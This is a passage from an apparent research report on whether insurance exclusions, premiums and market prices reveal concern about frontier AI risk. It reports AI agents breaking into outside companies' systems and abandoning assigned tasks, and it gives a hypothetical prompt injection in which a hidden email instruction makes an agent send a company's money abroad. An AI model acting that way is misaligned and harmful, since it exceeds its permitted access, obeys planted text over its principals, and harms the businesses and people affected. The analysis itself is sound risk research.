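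Researchers also need to separate the risks a company discloses from events that have already happened to it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) does this by comparing each of 1,901 AI incidents with the risk factors stated in the company's filings. It treats passages about lawsuits and reports of current events as records of things that have already occurred.

### Counting job advertisements

A company that expects trouble may hire people to prevent it. Researchers can count advertisements for jobs in AI safety, security or incident response, remove duplicates, and see whether the number rises before an incident. An advertisement is a better sign of intent than a statement in an annual report, because hiring someone costs more than publishing a statement. But companies advertise jobs they never fill, and they recruit some senior staff privately.

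An AI developer may advertise more safety jobs because it is growing, rather than because it is more concerned about risk. If its advertisements for safety jobs rise from 10 to 30 a month while all its job advertisements rise from 500 to 1,500, safety jobs still account for 2% of the total. Job titles can also mislead. A "safety" job may involve removing abusive posts or testing self-driving cars, so researchers have to read the job descriptions.

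### Other causes

Different concerns about AI can lower the same share prices, as happened to cybersecurity companies in 2026. On 20 February, CrowdStrike fell 8% and Okta 9.2% after Anthropic released a tool that finds security flaws in code. The Business Times' *Cyber stocks slide as Anthropic unveils Claude security tool* attributes the fall to fear of competition. Cybersecurity shares fell again in March on reports about Anthropic's Mythos model. RTTNews' *Cybersecurity Stocks Fall After Anthropic AI Security Report* (2026) says investors worried this time both that AI would make attacks more sophisticated and that it would reduce demand for conventional security products. It isn't possible to tell from the fall in price how much each worry contributed.

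In September, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Okta rose 3% to 6% before the market opened, while warnings about AI safety pushed chip shares down, according to Griffith's *The AI Safety Trade Has a Long Side* (2026). This looks more like a response to danger, since more attacks would mean more work for security companies. But chip shares could also have fallen because investors expected the warnings to slow AI development and reduce chip sales. In October, Palo Alto fell 7% and SentinelOne 9% on worries about how companies would finance their AI spending, as Moadel's *Cybersecurity Stocks Slide as AI Financing Jitters Spread* (2026) reports.

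First reactions can also reverse. *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?* (Privette, 2026) found that 13 cybersecurity shares had gained 64.4% for the year by 2 November, despite a selloff in April.

The table lists the main rival causes, with an invented example of each and a check that would help to rule it out.

| Rival cause | Change it could produce | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New law | Companies add a page on AI to their annual reports | Did companies outside the law's reach do the same? |
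| Ordinary lawsuits | An insurer excludes claims over AI-written text | Does the wording also cover attacks by AI agents? |
| Competition from AI products | A software company's shares fall after a model release | Did companies that AI could harm but not replace fall too? |
| Fear of an investment bubble | AI shares fall and lenders charge AI companies more | Was there bad news about profits or debt that week? |
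| Marketing | A developer says its model is too dangerous to release | Did the developer give up sales? |
| Imitation | Fifty insurers adopt the same clause in a year | Did each insurer study its own risk first? |
| General caution about new technology | An insurer excludes AI, drones and cryptocurrency together | Did it treat AI more strictly than the others? |

Regulators can have this effect without a new law. The SEC had repeatedly warned companies against exaggerating their use of AI, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that these warnings may help explain why more companies described AI as a risk than as part of their business.

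Marketing is easier to allege than to prove. In March the broker XTB suggested, in *Anthropic leak and a cybersecurity sell-off* (2026), that the leak about Mythos might have been a deliberate attempt to influence investors' mood, but it offered no direct evidence. Imitation is different because the firm being copied may have been responding to the risk. If one insurer studies rogue agents carefully and 49 others copy its clause, the first clause is evidence of concern about the risk, and the copies add little to that evidence.

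### Four tests

Four tests help distinguish responses to frontier AI risk from these other changes. They work best together, because a single test can rule out a real response or let through a change that has another cause.

1. Did the change precede public harm of the same kind? For rogue agents, the cut-off is 21 July 2026, when OpenAI admitted its agents' part in the Hugging Face breach.

2. Does the change grow with exposure to frontier systems? An insurer that fears rogue agents should charge more to a company whose agent can make payments than to one that uses a chatbot to draft emails. If it treats them alike, it may be copying a competitor or avoiding AI in general. The test works badly for catastrophe, which would also hurt companies that use no AI.

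3. Does the change follow news about danger rather than profit? A release of a more capable model is usually both. Google's disclosure in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May is more useful, since it revealed a danger without announcing a product, though investors could still have sold Google's shares over the legal costs.

4. Did the actor bear a cost by making the change? A developer that delays a model for three months loses sales, while one that publishes a statement of concern loses almost nothing and may gain attention. An insurer that refuses to cover an AI company gives up the premium. If it instead adds an exclusion, charges the same price and keeps its customers, it has given up nothing, and the exclusion is weak evidence that it thinks the risk is large.

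## Did insurers restrict cover before AI losses arrived?

American insurers began asking regulators for permission to exclude AI claims almost a year before the public learned that AI agents acting on their own had attacked an outside company. Verisk published its generative AI exclusions in July 2025 through its Insurance Services Office (ISO). Insurers started filing them with state regulators a month later, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). The forms took effect in January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, had introduced a much broader exclusion in 2025. By April 2026, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had also filed the ISO forms or their own equivalents, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026).

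### What the wording removes

A general liability policy has two main parts. Coverage A covers bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B covers "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and copyright infringement in an advertisement. The ISO forms let an insurer exclude generative AI from both parts, from Coverage B alone, or from separate cover for goods already sold and work already finished.

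Other insurers wrote exclusions for other policies, including errors and omissions insurance, which pays when a professional's mistake costs a client money, and directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when someone sues a company's leaders over how they ran it. The table compares the ISO forms with three exclusions described in National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*.

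| Wording | Policies it changes | What it removes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| ISO CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| ISO CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
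| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', errors and omissions, fiduciary | Claims over the use, deployment or development of AI by anyone |
| Philadelphia Insurance | Technology errors and omissions and cyber | Content that the policyholder made for a third party with generative AI |
| Hamilton Select | Professional liability | Claims involving the policyholder's own use of generative AI |

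The phrase "arising out of" makes the exclusions in the ISO forms broad. Suppose a builder asks a chatbot to estimate the load on a balcony, does the rest of the work without AI, and the balcony later collapses. The insurer could refuse the claim because AI contributed to one step. Courts may reject that reading, since they usually interpret ambiguous exclusions in the policyholder's favour. A lawyer who defends insurance disputes told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that no leading case had yet settled the question.

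The ISO definition of generative AI includes any system that learns from data and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. It covers both a small chatbot that suggests recipes and a frontier agent with access to a company's servers. The forms are therefore weak evidence that insurers' response grows with exposure to frontier systems.

Berkley's definition, which Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* quotes in full, is wider still. It extends to systems that only make predictions or recommendations, so it could include software that scores loan applications. The exclusion applies to AI used by "any person or entity", so a company could also lose cover because of an agent that somebody else was running. Hamilton Select's exclusion applies only when the policyholder uses the AI. Berkley's wording is closer to what an insurer worried about other companies' rogue agents would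 have written, but it would also suit an insurer that just wanted to avoid AI claims altogether.

ISO introduced its AI forms as part of a general update. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) lists new exclusions for assault and human trafficking in the same filing, along with changes on war and punitive damages. ISO added the trafficking exclusion because it expected more legislation and court activity. Insurers evidently write exclusions on many subjects because they expect lawsuits, so the AI forms don't necessarily reflect special alarm about AI.

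### Permission and use

An insurer that files a form with a state regulator gains the right to use it but may never do so. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that an underwriter may attach only to risky customers' policies. Some states also treat a form as approved if the regulator doesn't respond within a set time after filing, which gives insurers a reason to file early.

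According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, AIG told the Illinois regulator that generative AI claims would "likely increase over time", but that it had "no plans to implement" its AI exclusion. AIG wanted to be able to use the exclusion later.

Some predictions of rapid adoption came from people who would benefit from it. A co-founder of Testudo, which sells insurance for generative AI, told Independent Agent that 95% of insurers would use the ISO exclusions immediately. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the exclusions, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, and that insurers show strong interest in any new wording.

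The best public count came in August from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace. Rosanes reports that the company searched state filings up to 31 July and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions, 2,369 of them already in force. A year earlier there had been none. Monthly filings peaked at 413 in February.

The count of 2,369 filing records doesn't measure how many customers lost cover. A headline three weeks later referred to "thousands" of policies with the exclusion, but it was based on the same records. Each record belongs to one state, so a company that files one form across the country creates dozens of them. The records cover 49 states and the District of Columbia, an average of about 47 per jurisdiction. If every insurer had filed three forms in every jurisdiction, 16 insurers would have been enough to reach the total.

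A few insurers also made most of the generative AI filings. The data firm Insuraviews examined more than 40,000 forms that insurers filed between 1 January and 21 April 2026. Seven insurers made over 60% of the generative AI filings, and two of them, Liberty Mutual and AXA, made almost 28%, according to Big "I". Insuraviews' presenters took this as a sign of ISO's influence rather than of independent work by each insurer. By the previous section's reasoning about imitation, the 2,369 records reflect far fewer separate judgments about AI.

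Insuraviews also found that about 40% of the generative AI exclusions were in umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a customer's ordinary cover runs out. These policies contained roughly the same share of all exclusions in the sample, including those for long-lasting chemicals and war. Insurers therefore apparently treated AI much like other risks they excluded, rather than as an unusual source of very large losses.

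There is less evidence that insurers are using the exclusions than that they have filed them. The broker Gallagher says the exclusions have started to appear in general liability policies, according to *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*. In September, *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) still described a divided market with no clear standard. Use would be a stronger signal than filing, because an insurer that attaches CG 40 47 to a policy may lose the customer to a competitor that doesn't, whereas a filing costs little and doesn't commit the insurer to using the exclusion.

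### Mapping what insurers say they cover

Some insurers were adding AI cover at the same time as the exclusions appeared. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to map both in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They compared each of 55 threats, from false chatbot answers to AI worms, with each of 26 insurance items, for a total of 1,430 pairs. Fourteen of the items were products or add-ons that promise to pay for AI losses, six were older types of policy such as cyber insurance, and six were exclusions or groups of exclusions.

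Three people coded each pair separately, using public material available up to May 2026. They used language models to help find sources and check consistency, but chose the codes themselves. They discussed disagreements, and if they still disagreed about a pair, they gave it the more cautious code.

Four rules decided the doubtful cases:

- If an insurer's public description named a threat, the coders marked it as covered, even though they hadn't seen the policy.
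- If the description used a broad phrase such as "AI agent failure" that plausibly included the threat, they also marked it as covered.
- If the item was itself an exclusion, they marked every threat that its wording would capture as excluded.
- If the only evidence was a single press report, they marked the position as silent.

| Code | Meaning | Pairs | Share of pairs with a position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
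| Affirmative | Public material promises cover | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent | Wording neither clearly includes nor excludes the threat | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | Wording removes the threat | 91 | 19.7% |
| No position | Unrelated, or too little public evidence | 969 | Not counted |

The paper then describes four tiers of insurability. The affirmatively insured tier contains threats that several products purportedly cover, including false output, copyright infringement, leaks of sensitive information and model drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes). The silent tier includes employees' unapproved use of AI tools and attacks that run up a company's computing bill. The actively excluded tier consists mainly of threats that some insurers refuse to cover and others accept. Of the 91 excluded pairs, 39 come from Berkley's exclusion for directors' and officers' and similar policies,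 and 33 come from exclusions for architects, engineers and other design professionals.

The tier outside conventional private insurance contains three threats. The first is an agent that can read private data, receives untrusted content and can send messages out, which lets an attacker trick it into leaking data. Leung and colleagues think companies should redesign such agents before looking for insurance. The second is AI-washing, in which a company lies about its use of AI. Insurers have long refused to pay for deliberate lies. The third is the failure of one widely used model, which would cause correlated losses. Leung and colleagues consider only this third threat a new problem for insurance.

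The table counts pairs, and the paper doesn't give the number of threats in each tier. The tiers also overlap. For example, employees' unapproved use of AI appears in the silent tier, although several exclusions apply to it and no product expressly covers it.

The map measures what insurers say in public rather than what they would pay. Leung and colleagues call their count of affirmative pairs an upper bound, because a product page can describe broader cover than the contract provides. They had no data on claims, and the newer products had existed for less than two years.

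The finding that just over half of the positions are affirmative also depends on how the coders treated the ISO forms. They marked only three threats as excluded by those forms, although the wording could capture many more and their own rule for exclusions seems to call for a broader reading. If they had marked 39 threats, as they did for Berkley, and the extra 36 came from pairs with no position, the number of excluded pairs would have risen from 91 to 127. The affirmative share would have fallen from 52.7% to 48.9%, just under half.

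The map's row on rogue agents is the most useful for frontier AI risk. Five products had public descriptions broad enough to include rogue agents, while both of Berkley's AI exclusions (the second is for general liability and other policies) and the design-professional exclusions were broad enough to rule them out. The evidence dates from before July 2026, so insurers took these positions before the public knew of any such attack, which satisfies the test of timing. But most of the codes follow from general phrases about AI, which would apply to a rogue agent whether or not the insurer had thought about one.

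Insurers' attention also doesn't seem to follow recorded harm closely. In a companion study, Leung and colleagues compared the threats on their list with 3,054 AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Model drift had seven affirmative codes but no recorded incidents. Deepfake fraud, in which criminals imitate a real person's face or voice, was the most frequent recent threat but had only three affirmative codes.

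### Before claims, but after harm

Evercore ISI's analysts said that AI exclusions were arriving before losses, whereas insurers had paid for cyber losses under older policies before changing the wording. They said they knew of no insurance cover for the lawsuits against AI developers or businesses that use generative AI, and they cited *Financial Times* reporting that most potential losses were uninsured, according to Musselwhite. A lack of insurance claims is therefore poor evidence that nobody had suffered harm, because an uninsured company's loss never reaches an insurer's accounts.

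AI had already caused harm. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost £20 million after fraudsters used deepfakes of its staff on a video call. According to AI Central, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges that it lost $25 million in sales the same year because Google's AI search summaries described a nonexistent lawsuit against it, and it is seeking more than $110 million. A Canadian airline had to honour a discount that its chatbot had offered in error.

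The lawsuits had also become numerous. The Intelligence Council's *Chubb Is Excluding the Risk Its Own CEO Says AI Will Solve* (2026) reports that Americans had filed more than 700 over generative AI by April 2026. That was nine months after the ISO forms, but the number of suits had begun rising well before them. Gallagher found that AI-related suits of all kinds rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Patent infringement made up 11.9% of the cases, copyright infringement 11.2%, and privacy and similar personal claims 10.2%. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also finds that intellectual property dominates the litigation, while false information dominates the record of incidents.

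For ordinary AI liability, insurers restricted cover after harm had occurred but before most of the costs came due. CG 40 48 fits the lawsuits well because it excludes defamation and advertising claims but not physical injury. CG 40 47 and CG 35 08 exclude bodily injury and property damage, for which there was less of a record, although parents had already sued over a child's suicide that they blamed partly on a chatbot. Counting the three forms separately would give better evidence of what insurers expected than the total does.

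Some evidence suggests that insurers were thinking about AI agents before July 2026. According to Big "I", a growing number of filings in early 2026 defined generative AI to include autonomous agents. These definitions are the closest thing in the filings to an anticipatory response to unauthorised action by AI. They are still weak evidence, because they also included image generators and language models, and a careful lawyer would list every kind of product whether or not it seemed dangerous.

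Insurers restricted cover most where AI lawsuits were already under way, which suggests they were reacting to litigation rather than anticipating harm from rogue agents. Rogue agents have so far broken into computer systems, so we would expect insurers worried about them to restrict cyber cover first. But Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* reports that cyber policies remained the most stable source of AI cover, and that some insurers added wording to confirm that they would pay for AI-assisted attacks. The broadest exclusions appeared in policies for directors, employers and managers of benefit plans, where the typical AI cases concern misleading statements to investors and biased hiring.

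None of this wording is evidence about whether insurers expect a catastrophe. A general liability policy has a limit, so even without an exclusion the insurer would owe each customer at most a fixed sum. In a disaster that killed millions of people or brought down the courts, a clause about generative AI would hardly matter to anyone, so an insurer that expected such a disaster would gain almost nothing by attaching CG 40 47.

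### The cyber review of August 2026

The review by MSIG, QBE and Beazley followed the disclosed attacks by AI agents. According to Reuters, it covers whether an autonomous system fits a policy's definition of an attacker and who is liable when such a system causes a loss without human instruction.

Older cyber policies assume that someone breaks in. Suppose a company gives an AI agent the password to its payment system, and a hidden instruction in an email causes the agent to send money abroad. The agent had permission to use the system, so the insurer could argue that there was no unauthorised access. If the company's agent attacks another business, an insurer could ask whether the policyholder is the attacker, the victim, or a customer with a defective product.

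New wording could answer these questions in the customer's favour. Ryan Kratz, who heads MSIG's North American cyber business, said only that insurers would need to keep reviewing their policies as AI becomes able to attack by itself. Cyber insurers have a growing business to protect, as Munich Re estimates that the global market will grow from nearly $15 billion in 2025 to about $28 billion by 2030. Aon forecasts that nearly 20% of cyberattacks will involve generative AI by 2027, so an insurer that refused to cover attacks by AI would leave out a rising share of the attacks its customers worry about.

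In May, the map by Leung and colleagues showed no exclusion for the failure of one widely used model and no product that covered such a failure across customers. They predicted that insurers would respond first with lower limits for shared losses or with exclusions for failures at an AI provider. By August, some insurance executives were discussing something close to such an exclusion. But discussion commits insurers to even less than a filing does, and a shared failure could come from an ordinary software fault in a model that is not otherwise dangerous.

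### Why insurers wrote the exclusions

Insurers' main motive for the general liability exclusions was probably to clear up ambiguous wording. Older policies may give silent cover, which means they pay for AI losses because nobody thought to exclude them. PropertyCasualty360 presents the ISO forms as a way to "clarify" that general liability insurance was never meant to include generative AI, though it acknowledges that attaching them will generally reduce cover.

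An insurer can want clear policy wording on AI even if it thinks the risk is small. Suppose a policy with a $1 million limit has a 0.1% annual chance of an AI claim for the full amount, and a court would have a 50% chance of making the insurer pay. The expected cost is $500 a year per policy, or $50 million for an insurer with 100,000 policies. Adopting a standard exclusion that removes this cost takes little effort, so doing so shows only that the insurer puts the risk above zero.

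Insurers could have resolved the ambiguity by covering AI, but some may have excluded it because they expected heavy losses. AIG's statement to the Illinois regulator supports this, as does the Verisk survey, in which most respondents expected product liability claims within two years. But Evercore's analysts thought claims were unlikely for the time being, even under technology errors and omissions policies, which they considered the most exposed.

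Uncertainty about the odds of a loss better explains the choice. Fenwick reports that insurers cite the opacity of AI systems, the difficulty of modelling losses and the possibility of large-scale harm. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a federal database of AI incidents because insurers lack data on how often losses happen and how large they are. An executive at the broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not an error by an AI provider that produces thousands of claims at once.

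Insuraviews' presenters expect some exclusions to be blanket and others to restore cover for customers who disclose their use of AI and allow it to be audited. That split would support the view that insurers lacked information, because an insurer confident of heavy losses would have less reason to make exceptions for customers who answer its questions.

A more cynical explanation is that insurers exclude AI so that they can sell the same cover separately. Jones Day, which advises policyholders, notes that the industry is adding exclusions while trying to sell separate AI policies. AXA was among the leading filers of generative AI exclusions, and its AXA XL division has sold a generative AI add-on for cyber insurance since October 2024. Chubb has filed exclusions and also takes part in a Google Cloud insurance programme with an AI add-on. But most of the specialist cover mapped by Leung and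 colleagues comes from younger firms such as Armilla, Testudo and AIUC, which gain customers when large insurers withdraw.

The timing also fits poorly with the idea that insurers excluded AI mainly to charge separately for it. An insurer with that aim would want its new policy ready when it removed the old cover, and few of the companies that filed exclusions had one. In August 2026 Rosanes reported that contractors could find no replacement among admitted products (those sold by state-licensed insurers on regulated forms). The gap may have been narrower than that, because HSB, a Munich Re company, had launched AI liability insurance for small businesses in March.

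## What do insurance premiums and limits say about AI risk?

An insurer that covers AI losses puts a price on that risk through its premium. By making some assumptions, an outsider can estimate the chance of a loss from the premium.

### From premium to probability

Suppose an AI company pays $2 million a year for a policy with a limit of $100 million. The premium is 2% of the limit, and it has to pay for both the expected loss and the loading. If the insurer charges twice the expected loss, the expected loss is $1 million, which matches a 1% annual chance of a claim for the full $100 million. If it charges five times the expected loss, the expected loss is $400,000 and the implied chance is 0.4%. In general:

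implied chance of a full-limit loss = premium ÷ (limit × multiple of expected loss)

Insurers seldom publish the multiple of expected losses that they charge. If a premium doubles from $2 million to $4 million, the insurer may think a loss has become twice as likely, or it may have become less sure of the odds and raised its multiple from two to four.

The formula also assumes that every claim uses up the whole limit. If a typical claim is instead $10 million, an expected loss of $1 million implies a 10% annual chance of a claim. So at a multiple of two, the price implies at most a 1% chance of a full-limit loss, and the insurer may think the chance is much lower.

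A premium doesn't reflect how far a loss might exceed the policy's limit. Suppose the limit is $100 million. An insurer that sees a 1% annual chance of a $100 million loss expects to pay $1 million a year. It expects to pay the same amount if the possible loss is $100 billion, because it would still pay only $100 million. The premium is therefore the same in both cases, although the expected total harm is $1 million a year in the first and $1 billion in the second.

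Large companies often buy insurance in layers, and the layers' prices give a little more information about how likely large losses are. Suppose one insurer covers the first $50 million of a loss and another covers the next $50 million. If the second insurer charges $600,000 a year, twice its expected loss, it expects to pay out $300,000 a year. It must then put the yearly chance of a loss above $50 million at 0.6% or more, and the chance of one above $100 million at 0.6% or less. More layers would give similar bounds for other loss sizes, but only up to the top of the highest layer.

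### What dedicated AI policies cover

A few insurers sell policies written specifically for AI. Munich Re's aiSure covers errors by AI models, but the $50 million maximum mentioned earlier is small compared with the possible liabilities of the largest developers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies and insures AI agents. It and its competitor Testudo have ties to the Lloyd's of London insurance market. CFC has instead added AI wording to its existing technology, professional liability and cyber policies (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*).

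AI insurance policies differ in what triggers payment. A policy against model drift might pay when a fraud detector that initially caught 95% of cases catches only 85%. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. An agent that abandons its task to break into another company's servers is arguably acting outside its declared purpose, and nobody can fully explain how a frontier model reaches its decisions. On a strict reading, either condition could exclude the losses that matter most for frontier AI risk.

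Some insurance products may cover harm caused by a rogue AI agent, since Leung and colleagues found five with descriptions broad enough to include it. But a policy with a $50 million limit would cover only 1% of a $5 billion loss from mass harm. Its premium would be the same if the loss were $5 trillion, because the insurer would still pay at most $50 million.

Insurers often test a model in simulations before covering it, Hindustan Times reports. These tests detect common errors well but often miss rare ones. If an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without a serious failure, the insurer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3% per task. For a customer whose agent performs 100,000 tasks a year, that still allows up to 300 serious failures.

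Premiums for these policies are mostly private. The closest thing to a public price is a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, in which over two-thirds of business leaders said they would pay at least 10% more for dedicated generative AI cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites this as evidence of demand. The survey result can't be converted into a probability of loss, because it doesn't show what losses the respondents had in mind or what an insurer would charge.

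### The developers' own insurance

The largest AI developers want more insurance than insurers will sell them. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims because they could not buy enough insurance. The companies faced large lawsuits over copyright and other matters, so the shortage mainly concerned ordinary AI liability.

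About a year later the shortage remained. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, told Hindustan Times that the biggest AI companies would buy, and could afford, billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Nick Studer, who runs the insurance brokerage Marsh Risk, also said there was too little capacity, but that this was changing.

A company that wants billions of dollars of cover has presumably considered that it could lose billions. It may also want the policy to reassure regulators and investors, which is partly how insurers market cover to the major developers. Even a small policy shows that an outsider has examined the risk and accepted some of it. AI developers also have more ordinary liability to insure than earlier internet companies did. Section 230, an American law from 1996, largely shields websites from claims over what their users post,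 but it may protect AI developers less because their models help create the content.

The AI developer Anthropic warns in the filing for its stock market listing that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. But a company about to sell shares has a legal reason to list every grave risk it can think of, because investors may sue over one it left out. Anthropic is also describing the size of the harm rather than how likely it is.

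Trout and colleagues estimate that a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. They consider larger losses, such as those from the collapse of critical infrastructure, nearly uninsurable without government involvement. Even a well-developed insurance market would therefore not put a price on catastrophe in the sense used here.

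### Did cyber insurance become more expensive?

Most insured AI risk probably falls under ordinary policies. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from silent cover in cyber and other existing policies. The lead author works for AIUC, which gains customers when insurers worry about this exposure, though his co-authors include people from established insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic.

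Cyber insurance is the best place to look for a response to AI risk in prices, because the market is large and brokers publish its rates. In its 2026 review, *Carriers showing more discipline even as competition continues*, the broker Lockton said it knew of no cyber or technology policy that excluded AI. An insurer that expected AI to cause more attacks would therefore have to pay for many of them, and would want a higher premium.

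The broker Marsh publishes a quarterly index that compares rates with those of a year earlier. The table combines figures from Marsh's *Global commercial insurance rates fall 5% in Q1 2026* (2026) and *Global commercial insurance rates fall 6% in Q2 2026* (2026) with the third-quarter figures that Hemenway (2026) reported in *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*.

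| Quarter of 2026 | AI news | Cyber, worldwide | Cyber, US | All commercial insurance, worldwide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to March | First reports about Mythos, in March | −5% | −2% | −5% |
| April to June | Mythos Preview's capabilities | −4% | −2% | −6% |
| July to September | Break-ins by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google models | −4% | No change | −5% |

Cyber insurance rates did not rise after April or July. Worldwide, they fell in the third quarter for the 13th quarter in a row. In the United States, however, they stopped falling in the same quarter that the public learned about rogue agents.

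That timing is suggestive, but American rates were already levelling off. Lockton's median cyber rate fell by only 0.5% in the first quarter, and the broker expected rates to stay flat or rise by up to 5% in the next. The specialist underwriter DUAL also thought American prices were approaching a floor, as Araullo reports in *Cyber market approaching critical turning point in 2026, DUAL warns*.

Comparing cyber with other insurance suggests the same conclusion. In the last quarter of 2025, cyber rates fell 7% worldwide, while commercial rates as a whole fell 4%. In the first quarter of 2026, the two fell at the same rate. Cyber rates then fell more slowly than the whole market, by two percentage points in the second quarter and one in the third. Most of the change had therefore happened by the first quarter, before Anthropic published the Mythos Preview results.

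By a rough calculation, any response to AI must have been small. Suppose claims account for 60% of cyber premiums and insurers pass on any change in the claims they expect. If they expected AI to raise claims by 20% in the coming year, premiums would rise by 12%. The worldwide figure actually went from a 5% fall to a 4% fall, which would match a rise in expected claims of less than 2%. The American figure went from a 2% fall to no change, which would match a rise of just over 3%.

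A small recent increase could fail to show up in the index. If a typical policy cost $100,000 in the summer of 2025, fell to $97,000 by the following June and returned to $100,000 by September, the index would show no change. Some companies also renewed their policies in early July, before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. The last quarter of 2026 is a better test because every renewal in it came after that admission.

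### Competition and other reasons for flat prices

Insurers can cut prices to keep customers even when they expect more claims. Lockton's *Cyber Insurance Market Update* reports that cyber incidents reached unprecedented levels in 2025, yet premiums fell by an average of 11% and policies covered more. Since premiums can fall while a known risk is growing, they aren't a reliable measure of a new risk like AI.

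Insurers competed hard in Britain, for example. A Marsh broker told S&P Global that rates for midmarket customers had fallen 12% and that the market was "a bit of a bloodbath" (Dyson, July 2026). Insurers also added features to attract customers, so the price of a given amount of cover fell by more than premiums did.

Some of the downward pressure on cyber insurance prices was unrelated to cyber risk. Marsh credited a mild American hurricane season with helping to keep capacity and competition high across much of the commercial market in the third quarter. When insurers pay out less for storms, they have more capital available for other business, including cyber. A mild hurricane season could therefore offset some of the increase in cyber prices that fear of AI would otherwise cause.

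Cyber insurers have usually raised prices after losses. Rates climbed sharply in 2020 and 2021 as ransomware claims mounted. In the third quarter of 2021, American cyber prices were 96% higher than a year earlier, according to Insurance Insider US's *Marsh US pricing index rises by 14% in Q3*. But the 2025 attack that stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover for more than a month didn't push prices up, partly because some of the year's major victims had little or no insurance. In November 2025 an insurance professional told S&P Global (2025) that no loss had yet been critical enough to change prices. If insurers normally raise cyber prices only after claims, the lack of an increase in 2026 is weak evidence that they saw little danger in AI.

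Most cyber policies last only a year. CyberCube's *Cyber insurance in the age of Claude Mythos* (2026), from a firm that models cyber risk, says insurers need to know how wrong they could be over the 12 months before they can review their prices. An insurer could therefore expect AI to triple its claims in 2029 and still have no reason to charge more for a policy sold in 2026.

An insurer might also expect AI to prevent attacks. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to technology and security companies so they could fix flaws before criminals found them. The premium reflects the combined effect of better attacks and better defences, so a flat rate could mean that insurers expect large effects from both that roughly cancel out.

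Insurers did respond to Mythos in ways that wouldn't appear in a price index. Tom Draper of the cyber underwriter Coalition told Dyson that if attackers use advanced scanning to find weaknesses, insurers must do the same when they choose customers. Marsh also found that insurers scrutinized AI-related cyber risks more closely in the third quarter. An insurer that turns away its most vulnerable applicants can hold its average premium steady even if it thinks attacks have become more likely.

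Cyber insurance prices may still rise to match the risk. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* says insurers could raise rates gradually as the cost of incidents grows, or keep charging too little until losses force a sharp correction like that of 2021. S&P considers the gradual path more likely because American rates have been falling more slowly. A sharp correction would be reactive even if insurers had clearly foreseen the danger.

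### Reinsurance and catastrophe bonds

Reinsurers insure other insurers and carry much of the risk that one event will produce cyber claims from thousands of companies, so they have more reason than most to fear the failure of a widely used AI model. Lockton reports that in early 2026 they were concerned about AI-driven threats but still had ample capacity and kept prices stable for established customers. Some even lowered their risk-adjusted prices for cover that pays when an insurer's total claims for the year pass a set amount. A failure that hit many policyholders at once could trigger this cover.

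A catastrophe bond would be a better source of prices. Investors earn extra interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Suppose a bond pays eight percentage points a year more than a safe investment, and investors want extra interest equal to four times their expected loss. The implied annual chance of losing everything is 2%. If investors traded the bond often, researchers could see whether its price fell on the day of an AI incident.

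None of the deals that S&P Global Ratings describes is a catastrophe bond for AI. It counts only one new cyber deal in 2026, Cumulus Re, a $35 million issue by the reinsurer Hannover Re that pays out after major cloud outages. Cyber bonds made up 0.19% of the catastrophe bonds issued in the year to mid-July. S&P Global Ratings attributes the low issuance mainly to cheap reinsurance, which gives insurers little reason to sell bonds, rather than to a lack of investor interest. Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026) reports that a CyberCube executive likewise said in September that investors still wanted cyber deals. The article describes AI risk as a future factor.

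Outsiders can learn little about AI risk from existing cyber bonds. In July, the investment manager Man Group argued that these bonds should withstand the turbulence around Mythos because they pay out only when a single event causes very large losses (Artemis, *Catastrophe bonds and insurance-linked securities news*, 2026). Thousands of smaller AI-assisted attacks might not trigger a payout. The bonds' prices would therefore be a useful measure of investors' fear of one enormous attack if the bonds were traded regularly, but the Geneva Association notes that there is little trading after the first sale. It also attributes part of the bonds' cost to investors' uncertainty about an unfamiliar product, so a high yield wouldn't necessarily mean a high expected loss.

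### What a missing price means

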